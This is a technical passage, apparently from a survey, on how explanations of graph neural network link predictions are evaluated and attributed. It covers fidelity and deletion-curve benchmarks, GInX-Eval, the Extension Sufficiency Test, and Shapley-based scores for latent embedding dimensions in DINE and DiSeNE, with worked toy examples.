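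The names of these tests vary too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses Fidelity+ for adding the top-ranked features to an empty input and Fidelity− for removing them one after another, almost the reverse of the usual meaning. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls the removal test comprehensiveness and the keep-only test sufficiency. It applies both tests to predicted hyperedges, which can join more than two nodes, but it measures the loss of accuracy over a whole dataset, so a good result doesn't establish that any single explanation is correct.

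To measure fidelity, the evaluator must decide how many edges belong to the explanation. Insertion and deletion curves avoid this choice by using the whole ranking. For a deletion curve, the evaluator removes edges from most to least important and records the output after each removal. An insertion curve starts with no edges and adds them in the same order. If we rank the toy graph's edges as a–x, a–z, a–y, the dot product goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5 under deletion, and from 0.5 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1 under insertion. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early.

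### The 2023 benchmark for links

Borile and colleagues adapted these curves from computer vision to test explanations of predicted links, which earlier evaluations of GNN explainers had mostly omitted. They combined two encoders, a GIN and a variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE), with two decoders, the dot product and cosine similarity. A VGAE represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single point. The explainers they tested were GNNExplainer, integrated gradients, LRP and deconvolution, which passes the output back through the network to find the inputs that activated it most.

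Borile and colleagues began with two kinds of artificial graph. A stochastic block model divides nodes into blocks and links nodes mainly within a block, so the correct reason for a link is that its endpoints share a block. A Watts–Strogatz graph starts as a ring in which each node is linked to its nearest neighbours, then rewires a few edges at random. The correct reason for a link in this graph is that it completes a triangle. They left the random edges out of the test, since no rule explains them. Each node's only feature was its identity. They counted an edge as marked if its score was above a fixed threshold (0.5 for GNNExplainer, 0 for the other methods), or they chose the threshold that best separated important from unimportant edges.

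On the block model, GNNExplainer had the best specificity but poor sensitivity, because its masks are sparse and a block contains many edges that count as correct. On the Watts–Strogatz graph, where the correct explanation is small, it did about as well as the others. These results depend on the assumption that a well-trained model follows the rule that generated the graph. A model might identify a block from a few of its edges, and an explainer that returned only those few would be faithful to the model but still score badly on sensitivity.

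For real graphs, Borile and colleagues turned each curve into a single number by comparing it with the average curve for a random order. Let $A_+$ be the area where the explainer's curve lies above the random one, $A_-$ the area where it lies below, and $U$ and $L$ the total areas above and below the random curve. The area scores are

$$s_{ins} = \frac{A_+}{U}-\frac{A_-}{L}, \qquad s_{del} = \frac{A_-}{L}-\frac{A_+}{U}$$

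A score of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is the maximum. The scores are for test edges in the citation networks Cora (2,708 papers and 5,429 links) and PubMed (19,717 papers and 44,338 links), and in the drug-interaction network described earlier. The table gives the median scores for edge rankings with a GIN encoder and a dot-product decoder.

| Explainer | Cora, insertion | PubMed, insertion | Drugs, insertion | Cora, deletion | PubMed, deletion | Drugs, deletion |
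|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Deconvolution | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.23 |

Integrated gradients came first or tied for first in every column. Part of its lead over GNNExplainer may come from the test, since rankings that put harmful edges last score better, and GNNExplainer's mask can't separate harmful edges from irrelevant ones. On the drug network, the gap in insertion scores almost disappears. The scores also vary a lot between predicted links, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.40 for insertion, so a good median doesn't guarantee a good explanation of a particular link.

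The deletion scores are lower partly because of the normalisation. In the toy graph, the order a–x, a–z, a–y is the best possible for both curves, but if we use probabilities and let the areas range from 0 to 1, it scores 0.16 for insertion and only 0.07 for deletion. Neither score can get near 1, because all three edges together move the probability only from 0.62 to 0.73. The area score therefore reflects both the quality of the ranking and how much the model relies on edges.

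Borile and colleagues scored rankings of node features in the same way, and integrated gradients again did best, with insertion scores of 0.96 on Cora, 0.92 on PubMed and 0.88 on the drug network. In Cora and PubMed, which are citation networks, each feature is a word. The drugs had no features of their own, so each drug's features were the 128 coordinates of a node2vec embedding. A high score on the drug network means that the explainer found the coordinates the model relies on, but a pharmacologist would have only the coordinate numbers to interpret.

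### Two accurate models, two kinds of explanation

On Cora, the VGAE and the GIN predict links about equally well. The VGAE is better at ranking true links above false ones (an AUC of 0.952 against 0.904), while the GIN classifies more pairs correctly (78.1% against 74.4%). But with the VGAE as encoder, integrated gradients ranked edges barely better than chance, and the other explainers gave similar results. Borile and colleagues infer that the VGAE relies mostly on node features, while the GIN also uses the edges.

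A low area score could instead mean that the explainer failed, but several different explainers are unlikely to all fail on the VGAE when some of them succeeded on the GIN. If the inference is right, a user who asks which citations support a predicted link should get a different answer from each model, and both answers can be correct. An explanation of one model's prediction is therefore of little use for understanding why another model made the same prediction.

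The decoder matters as well. When Borile and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity and kept the encoder, the sensitivity and specificity of integrated gradients fell drastically, and the other explainers did similarly badly. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so two embeddings can stay similar, or become more similar, as information disappears. Suppose GNNExplainer multiplies the toy graph's two features by mask values $m_1$ and $m_2$. The embeddings of a and b become $(m_1,m_2)$ and $(m_1,0)$, and their cosine is

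$$\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}}$$

Setting $m_2$ to 0 raises the cosine to 1, and it stays at 1 however small $m_1$ becomes, so the penalty on mask size pushes $m_1$ towards zero. The resulting explanation is that no feature matters. With a dot product, the score would be $m_1^2$, so erasing the first feature would erase the prediction too. Borile and colleagues saw this collapse with edges as well as features, and GNNExplainer returned empty subgraphs.

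Integrated gradients fail differently, because dividing by the vectors' lengths tends to produce scores close to zero. With a threshold of 0, tiny differences then decide whether an edge counts as important. A developer who expects to explain a link predictor's output therefore has a reason to choose the dot product, even if both decoders are equally accurate.

### When removal makes an unfamiliar graph

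Fidelity and the curves are all computed by running the model on graphs with parts missing, so they share the explainers' problem that these inputs are unlike the training data. Amara and colleagues give an example using a GIN trained on mutagenic molecules. When they ran it on just the explanations of toxic molecules, the embeddings lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the model classified the fragments as non-toxic. Fid− would give the explainer a poor score, even though the fragments were valid reasons for toxicity.

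They then ranked explainers by fidelity on six graph-classification datasets, including three baselines: the annotated correct explanation, its inverse (which marks only the wrong edges) and random scores. The inverse explanation ranked first on a dataset of handwritten digits, and random scores ranked first on a synthetic dataset. The rankings also changed between datasets and between two ways of removing edges.

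Their repair, GInX-Eval, trains the model further on the reduced graphs. For each fraction $t$ from 10% to 90%, it removes the top-ranked edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1-\text{accuracy after removing the top } t \text{ of the edges}$$

A high score means that the model could not make up for the missing edges. On a synthetic dataset of houses and grids, removing the wrong edges first no longer reduced accuracy once the model had been fine-tuned, which is the desired result. Removing the correct edges reduced accuracy sharply.

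On this test, gradient methods (including integrated gradients) and removing one part at a time did no better than random scores on most datasets. This seems to contradict the link benchmark, where integrated gradients did best. But random scores also did about as well as the correct explanations on every annotated dataset except one about benzene rings, so failing this test is only weak evidence that an explainer is useless.

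Because GInX-Eval fine-tunes the model, it measures whether edges carry information that the remaining edges lack, not whether a particular trained model used them. If either of two paths is enough for a prediction and the original model used only one, the fine-tuned model can learn to use the other, and the path the original model relied on then looks unimportant.

GInX-Eval would also be harder to apply to links than to molecules. Each molecule is a separate graph, so an evaluator can remove a different explanation from each one, but predicted links usually share a single graph. An edge that explains one link may be irrelevant to another, and removing all the explanations at once mixes their effects.

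Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, leave the model unchanged and remove fewer edges, so that its input graphs closely resemble the original. Their version of Fid+ deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1, instead of deleting the whole explanation. Their version of Fid− keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with a probability of 0.9. Both average the result over 50 random draws.

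To test the measures, they took correct explanations and damaged them step by step, by dropping correct edges and adding wrong ones. A good measure should get steadily worse as the damage increases. For Fid+, this means a rank correlation of −1 with the number of wrong or missing edges. They used four datasets and two kinds of GNN:

| Dataset | GCN, Fid+ | GCN, robust Fid+ | GIN, Fid+ | GIN, robust Fid+ |
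|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Trees with grids | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| Mutagenic molecules | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Ordinary Fid+ has the wrong sign in four of the eight cases, while the robust version has the wrong sign in only one, a GIN on trees with grids. In that case, both versions rank the explanations in exactly the reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalises poorly on that dataset.

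When edges are redundant, removing only a few at a time can give a noisy estimate. In the earlier example, there are two paths with two edges each, and either path is enough for the prediction. If the explanation contains all four edges, deleting them all destroys the prediction, so Fid+ is 1. If each edge is instead removed with a probability of 0.1, a given path breaks 19% of the time, and both break only 3.6% of the time. Fifty draws would include about two cases where both break.

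*F-Fidelity* (2024), by some of the same researchers, adds fine-tuning to the evaluation. Zheng and colleagues point out that an explanation consisting of the entire graph gets the best possible score. Neither form of fidelity solves this simpler problem, so scores are comparable only between explanations of similar size.

### Faithfulness measures that disagree

The choice of measure can decide which explanation looks faithful. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) puts the common measures in one form. Each is the average change in the model's output when part of the graph is changed in a permitted way. The evaluator changes only what lies outside the explanation to measure sufficiency, and the explanation itself to measure necessity. The measures differ in which changes they permit and how they compare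 outputs.

For some models and graphs, an explanation can provably get the best possible faithfulness score under one set of permitted changes and the worst under another. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the changes used to compute it. In the accompanying experiment, two self-explaining models scored 81 and 78 out of 100 for sufficiency under one set of changes, and 82 and 84 under another, so their order reversed. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, and the experiment doesn't show that reversals are usually large.

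The same paper finds that Fid+ may not penalize an explanation for including irrelevant edges, a flaw unrelated to unfamiliar graphs. In a one-layer GNN, only the edges that touch a node affect its prediction. Suppose the nodes form a line and we explain the prediction for the node at one end. An explanation with only the relevant edge gets the same Fid+ as one with the entire line, because removing either cuts off the same message. The robust version has this flaw too, since it deletes the relevant edge with the same probability no matter how many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

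The proposed repair is to delete a fixed number of edges, in proportion to the average graph size in the dataset. If an explanation has one relevant and nine irrelevant edges, deleting one at random removes the relevant edge only 10% of the time, so adding irrelevant edges lowers the score. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged one model's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21, while the repaired measure fell from 54 to 34.

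They also question whether perfect faithfulness is a sensible goal. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they give different outputs for any two different inputs. For such a model, every edge in the computation graph affects the output, so the only perfectly faithful explanation is the whole computation graph, which doesn't show the user what the model learned. The proof covers node and graph classification but doesn't carry over directly to a dot-product link score, because changing one embedding in a direction orthogonal to the other leaves the score unchanged. Still, few edges will have exactly zero effect in practice, so a readable explanation has to leave out some that matter a little.

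### Explanations that pass the tests without explaining

In a self-explaining network, the choice of subgraph can encode the answer, as in the earlier example of encoded bonds. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that five published designs can achieve the lowest possible error with such a code. In its simplest example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more red or blue nodes, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then return the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier reads the answer from the colour of the returned node. The predictions are always correct, but the explanation contains none of the red or blue nodes that determine the answer.

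Such explanations also appeared after ordinary training. On a dataset of handwritten digits, a model called SMGNN classified 86.8% of the images correctly while highlighting background pixels. Another model, GSAT, highlighted the digits, so the failure isn't inevitable. Someone who controls the training can also deliberately produce misleading explanations, including ones that look plausible to people, so the fact that an explanation matches human expectations is no evidence that it is faithful.

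Existing measures often failed to detect the problem. On the coloured graphs, ordinarily trained GSAT models were 100% accurate, but Fid− rejected only 12% of their explanations and its robust version only 6%. The green node passes Fid− because the model's prediction stays the same when the green node is the only input.

The paper's repair, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), adds other parts of the graph back to the explanation in many combinations and records the largest change in the output:

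$$\text{EST}(S,G)=\max_{S\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G),f(G')\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the whole model and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. Checking every combination is too slow, so Azzolin and colleagues tried 50 combinations per explanation. On the coloured graphs, EST rejected 59% of GSAT's explanations. On the digits, it rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations but only 2.4% of GSAT's.

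They tested graph classifiers and argue that the results extend to node classification. They did not test link prediction, but EST only needs the model's output for parts of the graph, so we can apply it to the toy example. Suppose again that the model predicts a link when the probability is above 0.7. The explanation a–z gets a perfect Fid− score, but it fails EST because adding a–y lowers the probability to 0.68, and the model no longer predicts the link. The explanation a–x passes because the model still predicts the link whichever combination of the other two edges we add.

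EST can also reject a faithful explanation if one of the combinations is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms to reduce the risk of deceiving users. And EST doesn't detect padding, since the whole graph always passes.

### Evaluation frameworks from 2026

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, evaluate explanations only for predictions about whole graphs, not links. They train new graph classifiers to ignore the nodes that an explainer marks as irrelevant, then test these classifiers on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. An explainer's score is the percentage improvement over a classifier trained without its guidance. This can help a chemist look for causes, because real causes still hold when the data change, while accidental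 correlations may not. However, the score doesn't measure faithfulness to an existing model, and it penalises an explainer for correctly showing that the original model relied on an accidental correlation.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which is not specific to graphs, describes each measure by the comparison inputs it generates, the response that counts as favourable and how it combines the results. It shows that three existing criteria rank explanations differently. The framework covers tests of a fixed model, so it would apply to fidelity for links but not to GInX-Eval, which changes the model. *GRainsaCK* (2025) presents a software library for benchmarking explanations of predicted links in knowledge graphs.

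The framework that covers links most directly is *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the 2023 benchmark. It tests eight explainers on ten tasks that include predictions about nodes, edges and whole graphs, and it needs no known correct explanations. For a predicted link, it considers the edges in both endpoints' computation graphs and scores edges and features separately. Besides running time, it has three measures:

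- Effective compactness is the number of top-ranked edges that the evaluator must delete before the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100.
- Pertinence is the share of those deletions after which the output is lower than after the same number of random deletions.
- Stability is the similarity between explanations from repeated runs on the same input.

Across about two million explanations, Nerini and colleagues found no explainer that was best everywhere. Several widely used methods were stable but had very low pertinence, meaning they consistently returned rankings little better than random. Measuring pertinence still requires deletion, which may produce graphs unlike the training data. Ties also count against the explainer. In the toy graph, deleting a–x is enough to change the prediction, so only the first deletion counts. A random order also starts with a–x a third of the time, and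 these ties limit even the best ranking to an expected pertinence of two thirds.

High stability scores are easier to get than they look. For two lists of edge scores, each scaled to length 1, the measure is

$$1-\tfrac12\lVert \hat s_1-\hat s_2\rVert$$

This score can reach 0 only if the lists point in opposite directions, which is impossible for masks without negative values. Two such masks with no edge in common still score 0.29. On a large computation graph, two masks filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.65.

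## How is a predicted edge divided among latent dimensions?

A dot-product score is a sum over latent dimensions, so dividing it among them takes almost no computation. Choosing what to compare each term with is harder. The same term can be positive relative to zero but negative relative to the edge's other terms, or to the same dimension's terms on other edges.

### Setting a dimension to zero

For a candidate edge $u$–$v$ in an embedding with $D$ dimensions, let $x_d$ be the product of the two nodes' values in dimension $d$:

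$$x_d = z_{u,d}\,z_{v,d}, \qquad s(u,v)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} x_d$$

For example, an edge's four latent dimensions might contribute products of 0.6, 0.3, 0 and −0.1, which add up to 0.8. Setting a dimension to zero at either node removes its product from the sum and leaves the others unchanged, so the leave-one-out score is 0.6 for dimension 1 and −0.1 for dimension 4.

Adding dimension $d$ to any set of other dimensions also changes the score by exactly $x_d$, so $x_d$ is both its keep-only score and its Shapley value. Game theorists call a game with this property additive, and according to *Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (2025), a player's Shapley value in an additive game is what the player earns alone. A plain sum can't have the problem that redundant paths had, where either path was enough and each got a leave-one-out score of 0.

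The equality holds for DistMult if $x_d$ includes the relation's weight, but not for cosine similarity, because removing a dimension changes the lengths of the vectors. In the five-node toy graph, a is (1, 1) and b is (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.71. Without dimension 2 the cosine is 1, so that dimension gets a score of −0.29 even though its product is 0. CNE, the embedding that ExplaiNE explains, has a different problem. Its score subtracts a squared distance, so compared with a contribution of zero, a dimension can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

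### What the sigmoid changes

When a sigmoid turns the dot product into a probability, removing dimension $d$ costs

$$\sigma(s)-\sigma(s-x_d)$$

which depends on all the other dimensions through $s$. In the example, removing dimension 1 lowers the probability from 0.690 to 0.550, a drop of 0.140. On another edge, where dimension 1 also has a product of 0.6 but the other products add up to 4, the drop is only 0.008, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.

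The order in which we add the dimensions now matters too. Dimension 1 raises the probability by 0.146 if it comes first and by 0.140 if it comes last, and its Shapley value is 0.143. These numbers are close only because the sigmoid is nearly straight around zero. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes the same contrast for ordinary features. A feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature's own value when we explain the log-odds, which are the score before the sigmoid, but it depends on the values of all the features when we explain the probability.

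In the 2025 revision of *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, Piaggesi and colleagues argue that we can read a dimension's influence on the probability from its raw product, because the sigmoid always rises. The raw product does give the sign of the influence and the order of the dimensions within one edge, since removing a larger product always lowers the probability more. But it doesn't give the size of the effect or allow comparisons between edges. In the example, removing the 0.3 from dimension 2 lowers the probability by 0.068, over eight times as much as removing the 0.6 on the edge with a high score.

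Rankings over many predictions can therefore change with the scale. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that the order of a model's most important features changed in this way, and attributes the change to the non-linear mapping between log-odds and probability. The dot product is the simpler choice for dividing a score among dimensions, as long as readers don't interpret the resulting numbers as changes in probability.

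### DINE compares a dimension with the edge's other dimensions

In the DINE paper, Piaggesi and colleagues score an edge by its average product instead of the sum. For a set $S$ of dimensions, the score and the resulting utility of dimension $d$ are

$$\Delta_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} x_k, \qquad \mu_d = \Delta_{\text{all}} - \Delta_{\text{all but }d}$$

With all dimensions present, the average ranks edges exactly as the dot product does, because it divides every score by the same $D$. But removing a dimension also lowers the divisor to $D-1$.

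The paper expands the utility as a series, but we can derive an exact form. Let $\bar x$ be the average of all the edge's products. The products other than $x_d$ add up to $D\bar x - x_d$, so

$$\mu_d = \bar x - \frac{D\bar x - x_d}{D-1} = \frac{x_d-\bar x}{D-1}$$

If $r_d$ is the average of the other products, the same quantity is $(x_d-r_d)/D$, the formula we found for deleting a neighbour from a mean in the toy graph. Zeroing a dimension of the dot product corresponds to suppressing a message, and DINE's utility corresponds to deleting the edge.

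In the example the average product is 0.2. The last column of the table gives the Shapley value of the averaged score, derived below.

| Dimension | Product | DINE utility | Shapley value of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.067 | −0.072 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.100 | −0.133 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Dimension 3 adds nothing to the dot product, but its utility is negative because removing it raises the average from 0.2 to 0.267. The total stays the same but is divided by three dimensions instead of four.

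The deviations of an edge's products from their average cancel, so the edge's utilities add up to zero. Unless the products are all equal, at least one dimension gets a positive utility, even when the prediction is poor. For example, products of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 give a dot product of −1, or a probability of 0.27, but dimensions 1 and 2 still get positive utilities because they lower the score by less than the average dimension does.

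The same thing happens in an untrained embedding. If we fill the node vectors with independent random numbers from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, each dimension has a 50% chance of having positive utility on each edge. So a positive utility alone is not evidence that training put any information into the dimension.

The sign of a dimension's utility also depends on how many dimensions there are and how the embedding spreads a contribution over them. Suppose dimensions 2 and 3 shared the 0.3 equally, with 0.15 each. The dot product would still be 0.8, so the model's prediction would not change, but both products would be below the average of 0.2 and both dimensions would have negative utilities. If we then added four dimensions with products of zero, the prediction would again stay the same, but the average would fall to 0.1 and both utilities would become positive.

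To make the utility easier to optimise, Piaggesi and colleagues approximate it by $x_d/D$ when all embedding values lie between 0 and 1 and $D$ is large. They say the error is of order $1/D^2$. By the exact formula, the error is $r_d/D$, so it is of order $1/D^2$ only if $r_d$, the average of the other products, shrinks in proportion to $1/D$. This happens if each edge relies on a few dimensions and the rest have products near zero. If all 128 products are 0.25, however, every utility is 0, but the approximation gives about 0.002 for each dimension.

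### The Shapley value of an average

Piaggesi and colleagues also consider the Shapley value of the averaged score, but set it aside because computing it exactly takes exponential time in general. With 128 dimensions, there are $2^{127}$ subsets to check for each dimension, or about $1.7\times10^{38}$. For an average, though, we can derive a formula that avoids checking subsets.

Add the dimensions in random order. Dimension $d$ is equally likely to arrive when 0, 1, 2 or any number up to $D-1$ of the others are present:

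- If it arrives first, the score goes from 0 to $x_d$. (An average over no dimensions is undefined, so we set it to 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half.)
- If $k$ others are present with an average of $A$, the new average is $(kA+x_d)/(k+1)$, a change of $(x_d-A)/(k+1)$. Over all sets of $k$ other dimensions, $A$ averages out to $r_d$.

Averaging over the $D$ positions gives

$$\phi_d=\frac{1}{D}\left(x_d+\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\frac{x_d-r_d}{k+1}\right)=\frac{x_d}{D}+\frac{H_D-1}{D}\,(x_d-r_d)$$

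where $H_D = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1D$ is the $D$-th harmonic number. For dimension 1 in the example, $H_4$ is about 2.083 and the other products average 0.067, so the Shapley value is $0.15+0.271\times0.533=0.294$. The formula also reproduces the Shapley values of the toy graph's three edges under deletion (0.54, −0.21 and 0.17), because those edges contribute through a mean too.

In *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) derive the same formula for a statistical problem, measuring how much each observation contributes to an average of many test results. They also set the value of the empty set to 0. Any other value $c$ would lower every Shapley value by $c/D$.

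Since $(x_d-r_d)/D$ is the DINE utility, the formula simplifies to

$$\phi_d = \frac{x_d}{D} + (H_D-1)\,\mu_d$$

Once we have the utilities, computing each Shapley value takes one multiplication and one addition. Shapley values take exponential time to compute for a general score, but that is no reason to prefer the utility here.

Within one edge, the products, the utilities and the Shapley values all rank the dimensions in the same order, but their signs can differ. The utility is positive only when $x_d$ is above $r_d$, whereas the Shapley value is positive once $x_d$ is above $(1-1/H_D)\,r_d$, which is 52% of $r_d$ with four dimensions and about 82% with 128.

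If dimension 3 in the example had a product of 0.2 instead of 0, its utility would be −0.017 but its Shapley value would be 0.032. Training raises the dot products of recorded edges, so $r_d$ is usually positive for them, and more dimensions would get credit for each edge under the Shapley value.

Dimension 3's original product of 0 lowers both of its scores, so computing the Shapley value doesn't remove the oddity, which comes from averaging the products. The products themselves show how the decoder reached 0.8.

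### DiSeNE compares an edge with other edges

DiSeNE, the method from *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, replaces the comparison within an edge with a comparison across edges. Piaggesi and colleagues subtract the dimension's average product over the set $E$ of training edges:

$$a_d(u,v)= z_{u,d}\,z_{v,d}-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u',v')\in E} z_{u',d}\,z_{v',d}$$

Suppose dimension 2 has an average product of 0.4 over the training edges. Its product on the example edge is 0.3, so its score is $0.3-0.4=-0.1$, although its DINE utility is 0.033. The signs differ because 0.3 is above the average across dimensions on this edge but below dimension 2's average across the training edges. If dimension 3's average were 0, its score would be 0, whereas its DINE utility is negative.

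The formula comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, a family of explanations based on Shapley values. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$. The dot product is linear in the products of the two nodes' matching coordinates, though not in the coordinates themselves, and every weight is 1. Treating these products as the features and the training edges as the reference data gives DiSeNE's score.

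An edge's scores add up to the difference between its dot product and that of an average training edge. In the toy graph, the recorded edges a–x, a–y and a–z have products (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 1), so each dimension averages 1. The predicted edge a–b has products (1, 0):

| Comparison for a–b | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With the other dimension (DINE) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
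| With the recorded edges (DiSeNE) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Compared with zero, dimension 1 accounts for the whole score of a–b. DiSeNE compares the edge with an average edge, to which dimension 1 also contributes a product of 1, so by that measure dimension 1 accounts for none of the score, and a–b differs from the average only in lacking dimension 2. Both statements are correct. A pharmacologist who asks why two drugs scored high would probably want the first, while the second explains why they scored lower than known interactions do.

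Piaggesi and colleagues say that a dimension with a positive score increases the likelihood of the edge, but this is true only relative to the reference edges. For example, a dimension with a product of −0.1 and an average of −0.2 gets a score of 0.1, even though setting it to zero would raise the dot product.

The choice of reference matters as much as it did for node features. DiSeNE uses recorded edges, but a link predictor has to separate edges from unlinked pairs. If dimension 2 averaged 0.4 over recorded edges and 0.05 over unlinked pairs, its score on the example edge would be −0.1 relative to recorded edges and 0.25 relative to unlinked pairs.

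### When dimensions are correlated

Lundberg and Lee's formula assumes that features are independent, but the products in different dimensions are often correlated. In the revised paper, Piaggesi and colleagues reply that the dot product can be split into terms because it is a sum, even if those terms are statistically related. They describe the score as a dimension's marginal responsibility for an edge, which other dimensions may share.

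The reply is correct if a dimension is removed by taking an interventional expectation, which *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes from an observational one. An interventional expectation replaces the removed product with values from other edges, regardless of the products that remain. DiSeNE's formula is then exact, whether or not the products are correlated. In an observational expectation, the replacement depends on the remaining products, as in the stricter sampling that Covert and colleagues recommend, and the formula fails.

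Suppose two dimensions have products that are normally distributed with the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. On one edge, dimension 1's product is at its average and dimension 2's is 0.2 below its own. The interventional scores are 0 and −0.2, while the observational Shapley values are 0.05 and −0.25. Someone who knew only that dimension 2's product was low would expect dimension 1's to be low too, so dimension 1 gets a positive observational value for being higher than expected.

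Interventional scores are the natural choice for explaining what the decoder calculated, since the decoder adds the products. They also take much less computation than observational scores, which need an expected value for every subset of dimensions.

### From edge scores to an explanation subgraph

All the scores so far concern a single edge. To describe a dimension across the whole graph, Piaggesi and colleagues collect the recorded edges on which its score is positive. The explanation subgraph of dimension $d$ consists of these edges and the nodes they join:

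$$E_d=\{(u,v)\in E : \text{the score of } d \text{ on } (u,v) \text{ is positive}\}$$

The DINE paper uses the utility $\mu_d$ as the score, and the DiSeNE paper uses $a_d$. In the toy graph, both scores give an explanation subgraph containing only a–x for dimension 1 and only a–y for dimension 2. The edge a–z is in neither subgraph because its products are equal to each other and to their averages. The predicted edge a–b can't be in either, whatever its scores, because the subgraphs contain only recorded edges.

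Raw products would be of little use for this purpose because all three recorded edges have positive products in both dimensions, so both subgraphs would be the entire graph. DINE and DiSeNE produce embeddings with no negative values, so the products can never be negative. An edge gets a negative score only because the method subtracts the average.

The definition ignores negative scores, which Piaggesi and colleagues leave for future work in the DINE paper, and it counts an edge with a tiny positive score the same as one with a large score. DiSeNE also includes a weighted version that gives each edge the weight $\max\{0,a_d\}$.

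Some features of an explanation subgraph follow from the formula alone. The DINE paper illustrates these subgraphs with a two-dimensional DeepWalk embedding of the karate-club network. The utilities in this case are $(x_1-x_2)/2$ and $(x_2-x_1)/2$, so every friendship whose products $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ belongs to exactly one of the two subgraphs. Random vectors would also split the friendships into two subgraphs, though probably not along recognisable lines.

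The two scores also assign edges to subgraphs differently. DINE's utilities add up to zero over the dimensions of each edge, so every edge with unequal products belongs to at least one subgraph, but a dimension whose product is below the edge's average on every edge has an empty subgraph. DiSeNE's scores add up to zero over the training edges of each dimension, so every dimension with varying products has a non-empty subgraph, but an edge whose product is below the dimension's average in every dimension belongs to no subgraph.

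Suppose every node has a value of about 1 in one dimension, so that dimension adds about 1 to every score, while products in the other dimensions are much smaller. DINE would assign nearly the whole graph to that dimension. DiSeNE would subtract the constant and assign only the edges slightly above it, which is more useful for telling edges apart. But DiSeNE would also assign a subgraph to a dimension whose products range from 0.001 to 0.003 and hardly affect any prediction. Only the weighted version of that subgraph, not the plain set of edges, shows how little these edges matter.

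## Why do explanations of single edges not say what a latent dimension means?

Piaggesi and colleagues build every explanation subgraph from scores for single edges, yet the DINE paper argues that local methods cannot explain what a latent dimension means. There are several separate obstacles. Some disappear if we explain a different output or collect scores from many edges, but others would remain even if we had a perfect explanation of every edge in the graph.

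### Edge scores add the dimensions together

In the toy graph, deleting the edge a–x changes both coordinates of a's embedding. The edge's leave-one-out score for the link a–z is still 0, because the score shows only the total change, and the loss in the first dimension cancels the gain in the second.

This obstacle is easy to remove, because an explainer can treat any number that a model computes as the output, including the first coordinate of a's embedding. In the toy graph, that coordinate equals the score of a–b, so the deletion scores for a–b explain it too. Something similar is possible with stored embeddings, since ExplaiNE computes how the vectors change before using that to compute the change in the link score. But the result is still local, because it explains the value of dimension 1 only at node a, and the value at another node depends on other edges.

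### A number for something without a name

Dividing a link score among latent dimensions might tell a pharmacologist only that dimension 17 contributed 0.4. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) objects to such sums even for ordinary features. In its example, an explainer splits a predicted mortality rate of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2 for four named features. The survey calls this a black-box explanation because the user doesn't learn what the numbers mean in the domain or why it makes sense to add them.

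Knowing which feature contributed most to a prediction seems useful when the features have names. A doctor who learns that it was blood pressure knows which measurement to check, but a pharmacologist who learns that it was "dimension 17" has nothing to check.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions that define them, such as the reference value, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Even a completed checklist would show how someone calculated the 0.4, but not what dimension 17 means.

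### What attributions reveal about a model's behaviour

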